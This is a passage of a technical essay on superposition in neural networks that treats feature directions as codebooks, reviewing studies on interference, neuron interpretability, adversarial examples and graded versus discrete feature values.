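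An even more extreme example repeats the same d perpendicular directions until there are m of them. All leverages are then equal and R is exactly 1, but several features share each direction, so no decoder can tell them apart, and the codebook's minimum distance is zero. The floor applies to average interference, whereas a code designer would worry about the closest pair.

### Trained directions are less even than random ones

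The paper then computes R for 40 matrices from released models, which have between 576 and 4,096 dimensions. Its introduction describes all 40 as decoders of sparse autoencoders, but its abstract counts only 24 of those. The paper's list of models confirms that the other 16 come directly from LFM2.5-350M, a small language model that mixes convolution with attention. They are the down-projections of its MLPs, the blocks that contain the model's neurons. Each column is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

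All 40 matrices were further from the floor than random directions of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The standard deviation of the leverages was 9% to 47% of their mean, compared with 0.5% to 2% for random directions. So training leaves directions slightly less evenly spread than chance would, rather than spreading them out as far as the space allows.

"Slightly" seems right for the average. R is a ratio of squares, so even at 1.2018 the typical interference is only about 10% above the floor.

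The features with the least leverage are harder to read out. For each matrix, the paper calculates a number of simultaneously active features at which there is at least one feature that no linear readout with a threshold can read correctly for all yes-or-no inputs. That number is 13 to 45 in the released matrices, which is 4 to 40 lower than for random directions of the same shape. Like minimum distance, it describes a worst case that may never occur in ordinary text. The absolute numbers mean little, because at the number of active features these autoencoders normally use, the same calculation rules out such a readout for nearly every feature even with random directions. The calculation also depends on leverage, so its agreement with R isn't independent confirmation.

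The ratio depends more on the layer than on the number of directions. For the language model Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer, although other model families didn't show the same pattern with depth. For one layer of Pythia-160m, autoencoders with 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 directions per dimension all had ratios of about 1.07.

The unevenness of the directions must come from something the model learned, not just from fitting a sparse autoencoder, at least for the one pair of models compared. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, released autoencoders trained with the same recipe on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M and on the same ten layers of a copy with random, untrained weights. The ratios ranged from 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the untrained copy, while the lowest ratio for the trained model was 1.0105.

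### Whether a fitted dictionary is the network's own codebook

It's less clear that the 24 autoencoder decoders show the directions the network itself uses. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic test, many of the learned directions were wrong. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Such an autoencoder would presumably be near the floor and a fully trained one further from it, but those evaluations would give little reason to prefer either as the network's codebook.

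The leverage calculation also includes directions that an autoencoder never uses. The unused directions change the leverage of all the others, so two autoencoders that behave identically can get different ratios.

Comparison with the untrained copy doesn't settle this question either. It shows that the unevenness depends on the trained model's activations, but any uneven structure in those activations could cause it, such as a few coordinates with very large values, even if the learned directions don't match real features.

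The 16 down-projections are also above the floor, and they avoid these problems because nobody had to fit them. But they give only one direction per neuron, while a feature could involve several neurons, and they leave out what attention writes to the residual stream. Since the two kinds of evidence agree despite having different flaws, real feature directions are fairly likely to be somewhat uneven, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios.

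### The choice of loss can decide the outcome

In released models, too many things differ at once to say what causes the unevenness. The paper therefore also trains small networks from scratch, most of them with twice as many features as dimensions, and compares a loss that uses squared errors ($L^2$) with one that uses the fourth powers of the errors ($L^4$). A single error of 1 adds as much to the $L^2$ loss as 100 errors of 0.1, and as much to the $L^4$ loss as 10,000 of them. The $L^4$ loss therefore penalizes neglecting a feature completely much more heavily relative to reading many features slightly wrong.

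| d | R, $L^2$ | R, $L^4$ | R, random | Limit, $L^2$ | Limit, $L^4$ | Limit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

The limit in the table is for the feature that is hardest to read. A limit of 4.49 means that a linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature when up to four are active, but fails for some feature when five are. With the $L^2$ loss, it fails for some feature once two are active. The paper attributes this to large differences in the lengths of the directions. Some features have such short directions that combinations of other features can be mistaken for them.

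The $L^4$ networks do better than random directions on both measures, so gradient descent can find a well-separated codebook. Their advantage may not last at larger sizes, since their limit was 42% above the random one at d = 50 but only 18% above it at d = 400. All the networks were trained for 50,000 steps, though, which may have been too few for the larger ones.

The ratios of 18 to 32 aren't comparable with those of the released matrices, because the paper first rescaled those matrices' columns to length one. Rescaling is reasonable for comparing directions, but it hides the kind of neglect that ruined the $L^2$ networks. Instead of either loss, language models usually minimize cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so these experiments don't show which of the two cases a language model resembles.

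### Learned codes that keep their codewords apart

Engineers have used training to find communication codes that work well. In *Turbo Autoencoder* (2019), Jiang, Kim and colleagues trained an encoder network to turn bits into a signal and a decoder network to recover the bits after random noise had corrupted the signal. At moderate message lengths, the learned code came close to the best designed codes on standard channels and beat them on some less standard ones. In *KO Codes* (2021), Makkuva, Liu and colleagues started from the structure of two families of designed codes and replaced parts of it with trained networks. The resulting codes were more reliable than the originals at short and medium lengths, with a comparably simple decoder. Both groups designed some of the structure themselves or borrowed it from existing codes, as with the Turbo Autoencoder's shuffling of bits, which comes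 from turbo codes, but training chose the codewords.

These networks had only one job, which was to get the message through the noise. Their loss was the coding problem itself.

Separation can also come from training on an ordinary task. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer, the activations for all images of one class converged towards a single point. The points for C classes ended up equally far from their common centre, and, measured from that centre, every pair had an overlap of −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes each overlap is −0.11. No arrangement of C points at the same distance from the centre keeps the closest pair further apart. The classifier's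 decisions also converged towards picking the class whose point is nearest, which is nearest-codeword decoding. This is probably the best match anyone has found between a trained network and a codebook.

Training found this codebook under favourable conditions. Each image belonged to one class, so only one message was present at a time. The classes had equally many examples, and the layer had enough dimensions to hold all the points without crowding them. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied cases where some classes have far fewer examples than others. Past a certain degree of imbalance, the classifier's directions for the rare classes merge, and it can no longer tell those classes apart. Features in text are mostly closer to this imbalanced case, because their frequencies differ hugely, and many are also active at once.

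### Does redundancy appear where training supplies noise?

The learned communication codes suggest, more specifically, that a network should develop redundancy if it is trained with noise that redundancy can counteract, and is less likely to otherwise. Marshall and Kirchner tested something close to this with dropout. Their formulas predict that ten layers with 10% dropout each leave about 35% of the original capacity if the code has no redundancy and 90% if it corrects errors.

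Redundancy was measured using the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which show how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Three independent random bits vary equally in all directions, so their eigenvalues are all 1/4. In the three-bit repetition code, the bits always change together, so the eigenvalues are 3/4, 0 and 0. A redundant linear code should similarly have a few large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop.

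Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to compress and rebuild images, and varied the dropout rate. More dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall off faster. In the middle and late layers, it also made the drop more step-like, which they interpret as a sign of error correction. The step wasn't sharp, and they suggest that the learned code, which they didn't identify, is partly nonlinear.

Rapidly falling eigenvalues show that the activations are concentrated in a few directions. This could also happen if the network had discarded information, but random projections of the activations accounted for more of the variation in the input as dropout increased, which counts against that explanation. The data could also contribute, since the eigenvalues of natural images fall quickly, but this should have little effect on the comparison between dropout rates.

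The prediction holds up reasonably well for one kind of network and one kind of noise. Marshall and Kirchner also examined a large language model, where the eigenvalues fell off slowly at every depth, which they interpret as a sign of little redundancy. Developers now train many large language models without dropout, so this is roughly what one would expect. But it is only weak evidence for the prediction, because language differs from images in many other ways.

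Training can also separate codewords without noise. Neural collapse results from continuing to lower an ordinary classification loss, and changing the loss to use fourth-power errors gave the toy networks their well-spread directions. Codewords seem to move apart when the loss heavily penalizes confusing them, and noise is one way to increase that penalty. A more direct test would be to train the same language model with different amounts of noise in its residual stream and compare the leverages of the resulting directions. Marshall and Kirchner varied the noise and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measured feature directions, but neither study combined the two.

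### Neurons with one main job

Codes designed against noise normally spread each message over many positions. In Hamming's seven-bit code, every message bit affects at least three transmitted bits. In the coin-flip directions of Garg and colleagues, every feature involves every coordinate. If an MLP's neurons used a code like that, each neuron would respond to a meaningless mixture of features. For years, many researchers thought that neurons responded this way.

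Several studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated features less than they appear to. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and that another 7% or so have two related functions. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can mean different things. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be natural extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

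Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. In coding terms, the smaller networks had fewer messages instead of packing more codewords into the same space. The comparison with codes doesn't predict this, because a communication system can't reduce the number of messages it has to be able to send.

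The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the examples still looked mixed to him. In 2023, a project Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the 90% aren't directly comparable. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since re-examined 500 of that model's neurons and found one main meaning in about 70% of them.

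Two other studies rely more on what neurons do than on what makes them fire. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced how other parts of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive each neuron and use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but some were mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still serve different topics in different contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases, and the context determines what that output is for.

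If these results hold up, the code inside an MLP is much less distributed than a typical error-correcting code. They don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, so most of their output vectors would have to overlap even if each neuron had exactly one function. Linsefors (2026) makes the same distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

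Even if a neuron has only one job, other neurons may share that job. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The code looks very sparse by that measure, but the number of neurons needed per token still grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found this by applying the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one (21.5% compared with 37.9%) but about twenty times as many.

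Facts also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many of them are changed. We would expect the same of a redundant code, where no single position is essential. But the neurons involved generally represent different concepts related to the fact, so they are more like several pieces of evidence for one answer than several copies of one bit. If one fails, the others may still be enough to support the right answer, even though nothing restores the missing piece.

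## Interference that depends on the input rather than random noise

Redundancy works in a code because noise rarely damages every copy of a message in the same way. Interference between features does damage every copy in the same way. Shi and colleagues split the reading that a vector $b_i$ takes from the activations into three parts:

$$b_i \cdot h = (b_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i \cdot \xi$$

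The first part is the signal and the sum is the interference. The vector ξ is whatever the features don't explain, which may include real noise and structure that nobody has modelled yet. Training fixes the directions and the readouts, and the input determines the feature values, so if ξ is zero, the input fully determines the reading.

In the triangle, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. Then h is $w_1 + w_2$ and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readings for both active features are half their true value. The same input gives the same readings every time, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce the error. With independent noise of typical size 0.5, averaging over a thousand runs would cut the error to about 0.016.

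A stronger signal doesn't help either. If both features have the value 10, both are read as 5. In a noisy channel, the noise stays the same size when the signal becomes ten times as large, so it matters much less, but interference grows with the features that cause it.

However, a decoder that knows which two features are active can undo a fixed error exactly by solving two equations, as before.

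### Why a layer without noise has no Shannon capacity

For a channel that adds Gaussian noise, Shannon's capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per transmitted number, where S is the average power of the signal and N that of the noise. Once the noise is small, halving its typical size adds about one bit, and this continues without limit as the noise approaches zero. A layer that computes h exactly from real-valued features therefore has no finite Shannon capacity, so there is no threshold of that kind for a network to approach or exceed.

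A single dimension is enough to show this. Suppose the yes-or-no features have the "directions" 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the activation h is 5, features 1 and 3 must be present, because every whole number has only one binary expansion. The activation is still a weighted sum of feature directions, and with exact arithmetic it can store any number of features this way.

Storing each feature as a binary digit of a single number would work poorly in a real network. A linear readout can't extract the digits, and the scheme soon runs out of precision. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 but rounds 257 to 256. With nine features, features 1 and 9 together (1 + 256) would look the same as feature 9 alone.

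Shi and colleagues calculate that a layer has at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ distinguishable states if each of its d activations lies between −R and R and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable. For two activations between −1 and 1 and a δ of 0.01, the limit is 40,401. Rearranging the feature directions changes what these states mean but can't create more of them.

More precision doesn't help when different combinations of features produce the same activations. In the triangle, for example, the activations are the same whether all three features are equally active or none are. More precision also doesn't help researchers identify unknown feature directions, since different sets of directions can explain the same activations equally well.

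### Subtracting interference

Radio engineers have dealt with this kind of interference for decades. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how weakly the signals in a set can correlate with one another, which matters when many transmitters share a frequency band. In many third-generation mobile networks, each phone multiplies its bits by its own signature sequence. The base station receives the sum of all the signals and takes the inner product with each signature. Each result contains that phone's own signal, the overlap with every other phone's signature, and real noise from the receiver, the same three parts as the formula above.

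Since the base station knows the signatures, it doesn't have to treat the other phones as noise. It can estimate the strongest signal, subtract it, and read the others from what remains. This also works on the triangle with values 1, 0.2 and 0, where a linear readout with a ReLU lost feature 2. The strongest reading is 0.9, for feature 1. After subtracting $0.9\,w_1$ from h, feature 2 reads 0.15. Then subtracting $0.15\,w_2$ leaves a reading of 0.075 for feature 1, which the decoder adds to its earlier estimate. After two rounds the estimates are 0.975 and 0.1875, and each further round cuts the remaining errors to a quarter.

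Each step depends on the result of the one before, so a single layer of readouts can't do this. (Whether later layers suppress interference in some other way is an empirical question.) The method can also make the readings worse, because subtracting a feature that isn't there adds new interference to all the remaining ones.

### When random noise is still a good model

Treating interference as random noise often gives a good estimate of error size on typical inputs. If feature directions are random and d is 1,000, two directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032. When 25 features are active with value 1, each adds its overlap to the reading of an absent feature. If the signs of these overlaps are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical error is √25 × 0.032, or about 0.16. If all the signs agree, the error is 25 × 0.032, or about 0.8.

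A detector that reports every feature reading above 0.5 copes easily with an error of 0.16. With an error of 0.79, it reports a feature that isn't there, and if the aligned overlaps are negative it misses one that is there, because the reading falls from 1 to 0.21. (Ruling out every case like this is what made the required width grow roughly with k².)

The chance that 25 random signs are all positive is about one in 34 million. Partial alignment is more common, and in a layer with 10,000 features, around eight absent ones would read above the threshold on a typical input. But the same eight would do so every time that input came up, because only the choice of input is random.

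Treating interference as random noise works only when many active features contribute similar amounts. It fails in the triangle, where one active feature can shift a reading by half that feature's value. It also fails if training has made the signs of the overlaps depend on which features occur together. In a long passage written entirely in French, the French feature adds a similar error to the same readouts at every token, so averaging over the passage won't remove it.

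### Inputs that align the interference

Someone can also create the alignment deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. For instance, a classifier may label a picture a car when people still see a truck.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. A network can suppress small false readings with a negative bias, but only while the total interference stays small. An attacker can push the total past that limit by changing many features at once, each by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the same reading.

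Suppose 10,000 features share the 1,000 dimensions from before, and the attacker changes the list of feature values by a vector of length 0.1. Changing only the target feature moves its reading by 0.1. Spreading the change over the other features in proportion to their overlaps with the target moves that reading by about 0.32, although the typical feature changes by only 0.001. For random feature directions, spreading the change multiplies its effect by about $\sqrt{m/d}$, which increases with the number of features per dimension.

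Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency in trained toy models, where vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, although they hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 30 models that each stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. For attacks built directly from the weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With gradient-based attacks, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped where the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

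These experiments change superposition by making features rarer, which also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think this should make models with more superposition appear less vulnerable than they are, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass on a disturbance. If so, the true relationship between superposition and vulnerability is stronger than the measured one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, the correct class is the one with the most evidence, and the network has to squeeze everything through a narrow linear layer. If E is the matrix that maps inputs to that layer, the most effective small change for turning class s into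 class t is

$$\delta \propto E^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, the input directions for each class lined up with that class's readout. The attack given by the formula therefore changes the evidence for every class, including classes other than s and t, in proportion to the class's overlap with $w_t - w_s$. Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this predicted attack, compared with 0.00 for random directions.

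The formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so a good search should find something close to it, and that agreement is only weak evidence about superposition. A better test is to give the layer as many dimensions as there are classes. The network then learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs. So superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, at least in small linear networks.

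Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which classify images, and checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In models without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

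Superposition at the output therefore affects what an attack looks like, but it seems to matter much less for whether the attack succeeds. Shi and colleagues point out that these classifiers resisted attacks poorly, and about equally so at every width. Interference in earlier layers could still be why the attacks succeed, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

Adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition. One is that a classifier sums over thousands of pixels, so tiny changes that all match the signs of the weights can add up to a large effect. This is the same arithmetic as 0.79 against 0.16, but it needs no overlapping features. Another, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change can erase or reverse. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a feature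 may be fragile because of how the network represents it. The same feature could be robust if its direction were perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, should reduce it. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models it did, and the average overlap in a robust model was about half that in an ordinary one. They also compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 given different amounts of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

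Counting active autoencoder features gave more direct evidence of interference. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

The toy result also fits the theory of non-robust features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, even at sparsity levels where ordinary training kept all 100. On this account, superposition falls because the network drops non-robust features, and the remaining features don't need to overlap as much.

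But the experiment's design makes that outcome very likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the weak ones, so they largely determine the average input's length. The attack's size is a tenth of that length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, whatever its direction.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They first compute each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then an effective number of features,

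$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4. If one has 97% of the activation and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F in classifiers with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in those with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers rose up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without it has to prune them.

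F doesn't measure overlaps, so a network could have more features and still arrange them to be harder to attack. F also depends on how well the autoencoder works. Still, the results make it hard to argue that robustness simply means less superposition. There is good evidence that aligned interference can cause adversarial examples, but fairly weak evidence that it is their main cause in large networks.

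### Whether different models share their interference

Running one network repeatedly can't average interference away, but averaging over several networks might. If each network arranged its features independently, the errors in their readings would be unrelated, much more like channel noise, and averaging over n networks would reduce the typical error by a factor of about √n.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines interference through the effective weights between features. In a toy model that should return its input, each feature should affect only itself. Because the features share dimensions, different features also have small connections between them, called interference weights. These are not useful, since the loss would be no worse without them. Olah et al. trained two models from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions,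 and stopped before convergence. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other.

They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it. When they trained the models to convergence, the interference weights became more structured, although the weights still didn't agree perfectly. The features in this model occur independently of one another, so nothing in the data favors one arrangement over another. In a variant with two groups of features that never occur together, the weights between the groups were distributed differently from those within a group and included some large negative values.

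Experiments by Stevinson and colleagues suggest that correlations in the data strongly affect whether attacks transfer between networks. They trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions from different seeds and tried attacks made for one network on another. When the inputs were independent, 5% of attacks transferred. When each class had a partner that was active at the same time, 33% did. When neighbouring classes in a circular order tended to be active together, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Rotating all the directions makes no difference, because the overlaps stay the same. The overlaps in their vision transformers were also similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up closer together.

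Language has many correlations, so its interference may be partly shared too. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched the autoencoder features of two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, for pairs with overlapping directions but unrelated descriptions. Pushing the activations along one feature's direction made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap.

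Text that strongly activated the interfering features found in both small models was then put in front of prompts for larger models. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this brought a word of the intended type into the top 30 predictions in 28.2% of cases for locations, compared with 24.5% for random text. For science words the rates were 48.2% and 42.2%. The effect was absent for some other types of feature, and for science words in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct the rates were almost the same, at 20.4% and 20.2%. In a few cases text from weakly overlapping features worked better than text from strongly overlapping ones, which would be unexpected if the overlap caused the effect.

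Some of these pairs may be related after all. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a less obvious connection in 459,229 of the shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a model had to choose between a strongly overlapping pair and a weakly overlapping one whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the features for Beethoven and for frustration overlap, and the researchers speculate that this is because texts about Beethoven often discuss his deafness. An overlap like that reflects the training text, so another model trained on similar text would probably learn it too.

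On a conference slide, Gong and colleagues describe superposition in language models as "NOT random". The evidence supports the weaker claim that some overlaps recur across models more often than chance would explain. This is compatible with the toy model of Olah and colleagues if correlations in the data fix some overlaps and the random seed determines the others. Averaging over models would then remove only the overlaps that depend on the seed.

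### Dropout and rounding

Networks do have some random noise, and dropout is the clearest case. In the example with 1,000 dimensions and 25 active features, suppose every direction is spread evenly over all the neurons. Dropping 10% of the neurons and scaling up the rest to compensate adds an error of about 0.05 to a typical reading, about a third of the 0.16 from interference. A feature stored on a single neuron would disappear in one run out of ten. Spreading features out helps here for the same reason that it helps in a code, and averaging over runs would also reduce the error.

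This protection may reduce the number of features a network can represent. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half, with the sharpest drops in the narrowest ones. They suggest that redundant copies use up the available capacity. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may also have learned less. Networks normally run without dropout after training.

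Rounding remains after training, but it isn't itself random, since the same number always rounds the same way. It can still make results differ between runs if a processor adds numbers in a different order each time. Rounding errors are usually tiny, although they can build up over many layers. In the example, rounding the activations to bfloat16 once changes a typical reading by about 0.0003, hundreds of times less than the interference.

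Precision is therefore unlikely to limit how many features such a layer can hold. A linear readout would make the same errors of 0.16 even if the activations were perfectly precise.

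## Graded values rather than discrete messages

An error of 0.16 would do no harm on a digital line that carries only the voltages 0 and 1. A repeater that receives 0.84 or 1.16 outputs exactly 1, so the next stretch of wire starts with a clean signal. Errors don't add up, even over a thousand noisy stretches, as long as each one stays below 0.5.

A digital repeater can round a received signal of 0.84 to 1 because 0.84 is not a valid message. If a feature can take any value, 0.84 may be correct, so rounding it might introduce an error instead of correcting one.

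Redundancy still helps with graded values, but it can't restore them exactly. If a sender transmits 0.6 three times and the receiver gets 0.62, 0.55 and 0.66, the receiver can tell from the disagreement that there were errors. The average, 0.61, is closer to 0.6 than any of the copies, but it's still off by 0.01. More copies would reduce the typical error but not eliminate it.

Suppose 25 features are active in a 1,000-dimensional activation vector h, and a small random vector is added to h. A decoder given the list of active features can remove any part of this disturbance that no combination of their directions could produce. On average, this leaves about 16% of the disturbance's length (the square root of 25/1,000). From h alone, the decoder cannot distinguish the remaining part from a real change in the 25 values. Curto and colleagues similarly point out that in brain codes that use exact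 firing rates, a small change in the rates tends to produce another valid codeword.

### Making a graded value discrete

A network could create gaps itself by using only some of the possible values. Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, examine the drawbacks of this in models of how a brain might remember a position. In these models, feedback between neurons sustains a different pattern of activity for each position along a track. Neighbouring patterns are equally stable, so noise can shift the activity from one to the next with nothing to restore it. The remembered position then drifts like a random walk.

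An older remedy is to make only some positions stable. In the simulations, a network with 8 stable positions held its state but rounded every position to one of the 8. With 16 stable positions, noise could push the activity from one to the next, and the drift returned.

The cause is a lack of distance between codewords. If each neuron responds to a single stretch of the track, it switches on once and off once as the position moves along the track. N neurons then switch at most 2N times, so adding stable positions leaves fewer switches between neighbouring ones. Cotteret and colleagues instead let each neuron respond at several regularly spaced positions, as grid cells in the brain do. The neurons then switch many more times along the same track, which allows more stable positions without making their codewords more alike. With 4,096 neurons, the model could hold a position on a one-metre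 track to about a millimetre, even though noise set 10% of the neurons at random at every step.

So snapping can work for graded quantities if the network has enough room to separate the values. But this model uses 4,096 neurons for one number, while a language model layer of that width probably has to hold many thousands of features. It also relies on feedback that repeatedly returns the activity to a stable pattern. Experiments would have to determine whether the activation plateaus in language models (regions where small changes to the activations barely affect later layers) are a form of snapping.

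### Detecting features and recovering their values

Part of the message may be discrete even when the feature values are graded, because a decoder has to determine both which features are active and how strongly. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* treats these as separate tasks with different limits.

If m exceeds d, a linear readout can't recover the values exactly for all inputs, because the Welch bound rules out zero interference for any choice of readout vectors.

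Detection only requires each reading to fall on the correct side of a threshold, and this can work for every permitted input. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, with yes-or-no features, one active feature gives the readings 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and two give 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A threshold of 0.25 is right in all these cases, even though each active feature reads 0.5 instead of 1 when two are active. Since every reading is at least 0.25 away from the threshold, no disturbance of h shorter than 0.25 can change an answer. This margin plays the same role as half the minimum distance of a code.

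Graded values can also prevent the decoder from detecting an active feature. In the earlier example with values 1 and 0.2, the ReLU erased the weaker feature. Raising the weaker value to 0.4 is still not enough, since the readouts are then 0.8 for feature 1 and −0.1 for feature 2. Lowering the threshold for feature 2 below −0.1 wouldn't help, because the decoder would then report feature 2 even on an empty input, where its readout is 0.

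With two active features in the triangle, the weaker one gets a positive reading only if its value is more than half the stronger one's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* derives a general condition of this kind for active features with values between α and 1. By this condition, a linear readout with a threshold can detect every feature in the triangle on all inputs with up to k active features only if 1 + 2α is greater than k. With two active features, α must therefore exceed 0.5, whichever readout vectors one chooses. The margin also shrinks as α falls, from 0.25 for yes-or-no features to 0.05 when α is 0.6.

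If active values can be arbitrarily close to zero, a barely active feature looks almost the same as an absent one, and no threshold reliably separates the two, whatever directions represent the features. Detection is therefore a discrete problem only if there is a gap between zero and the smallest active value. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has no such gap, since its active features can take any value from 0 to 1.

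The training loss of that model doesn't require reliable detection. Missing a feature with the value 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the squared error, compared with 1 for missing a feature at full strength. In the example with values 1 and 0.4, the decoder misses half of the active features, but its squared error is 0.2, compared with 1.16 for a decoder that outputs only zeros.

### Features that mark presence and features that carry a value

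How much the lack of snapping matters depends on what the network uses a feature for. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a number, such as a coordinate or an angle, that a linear readout can estimate with little error.

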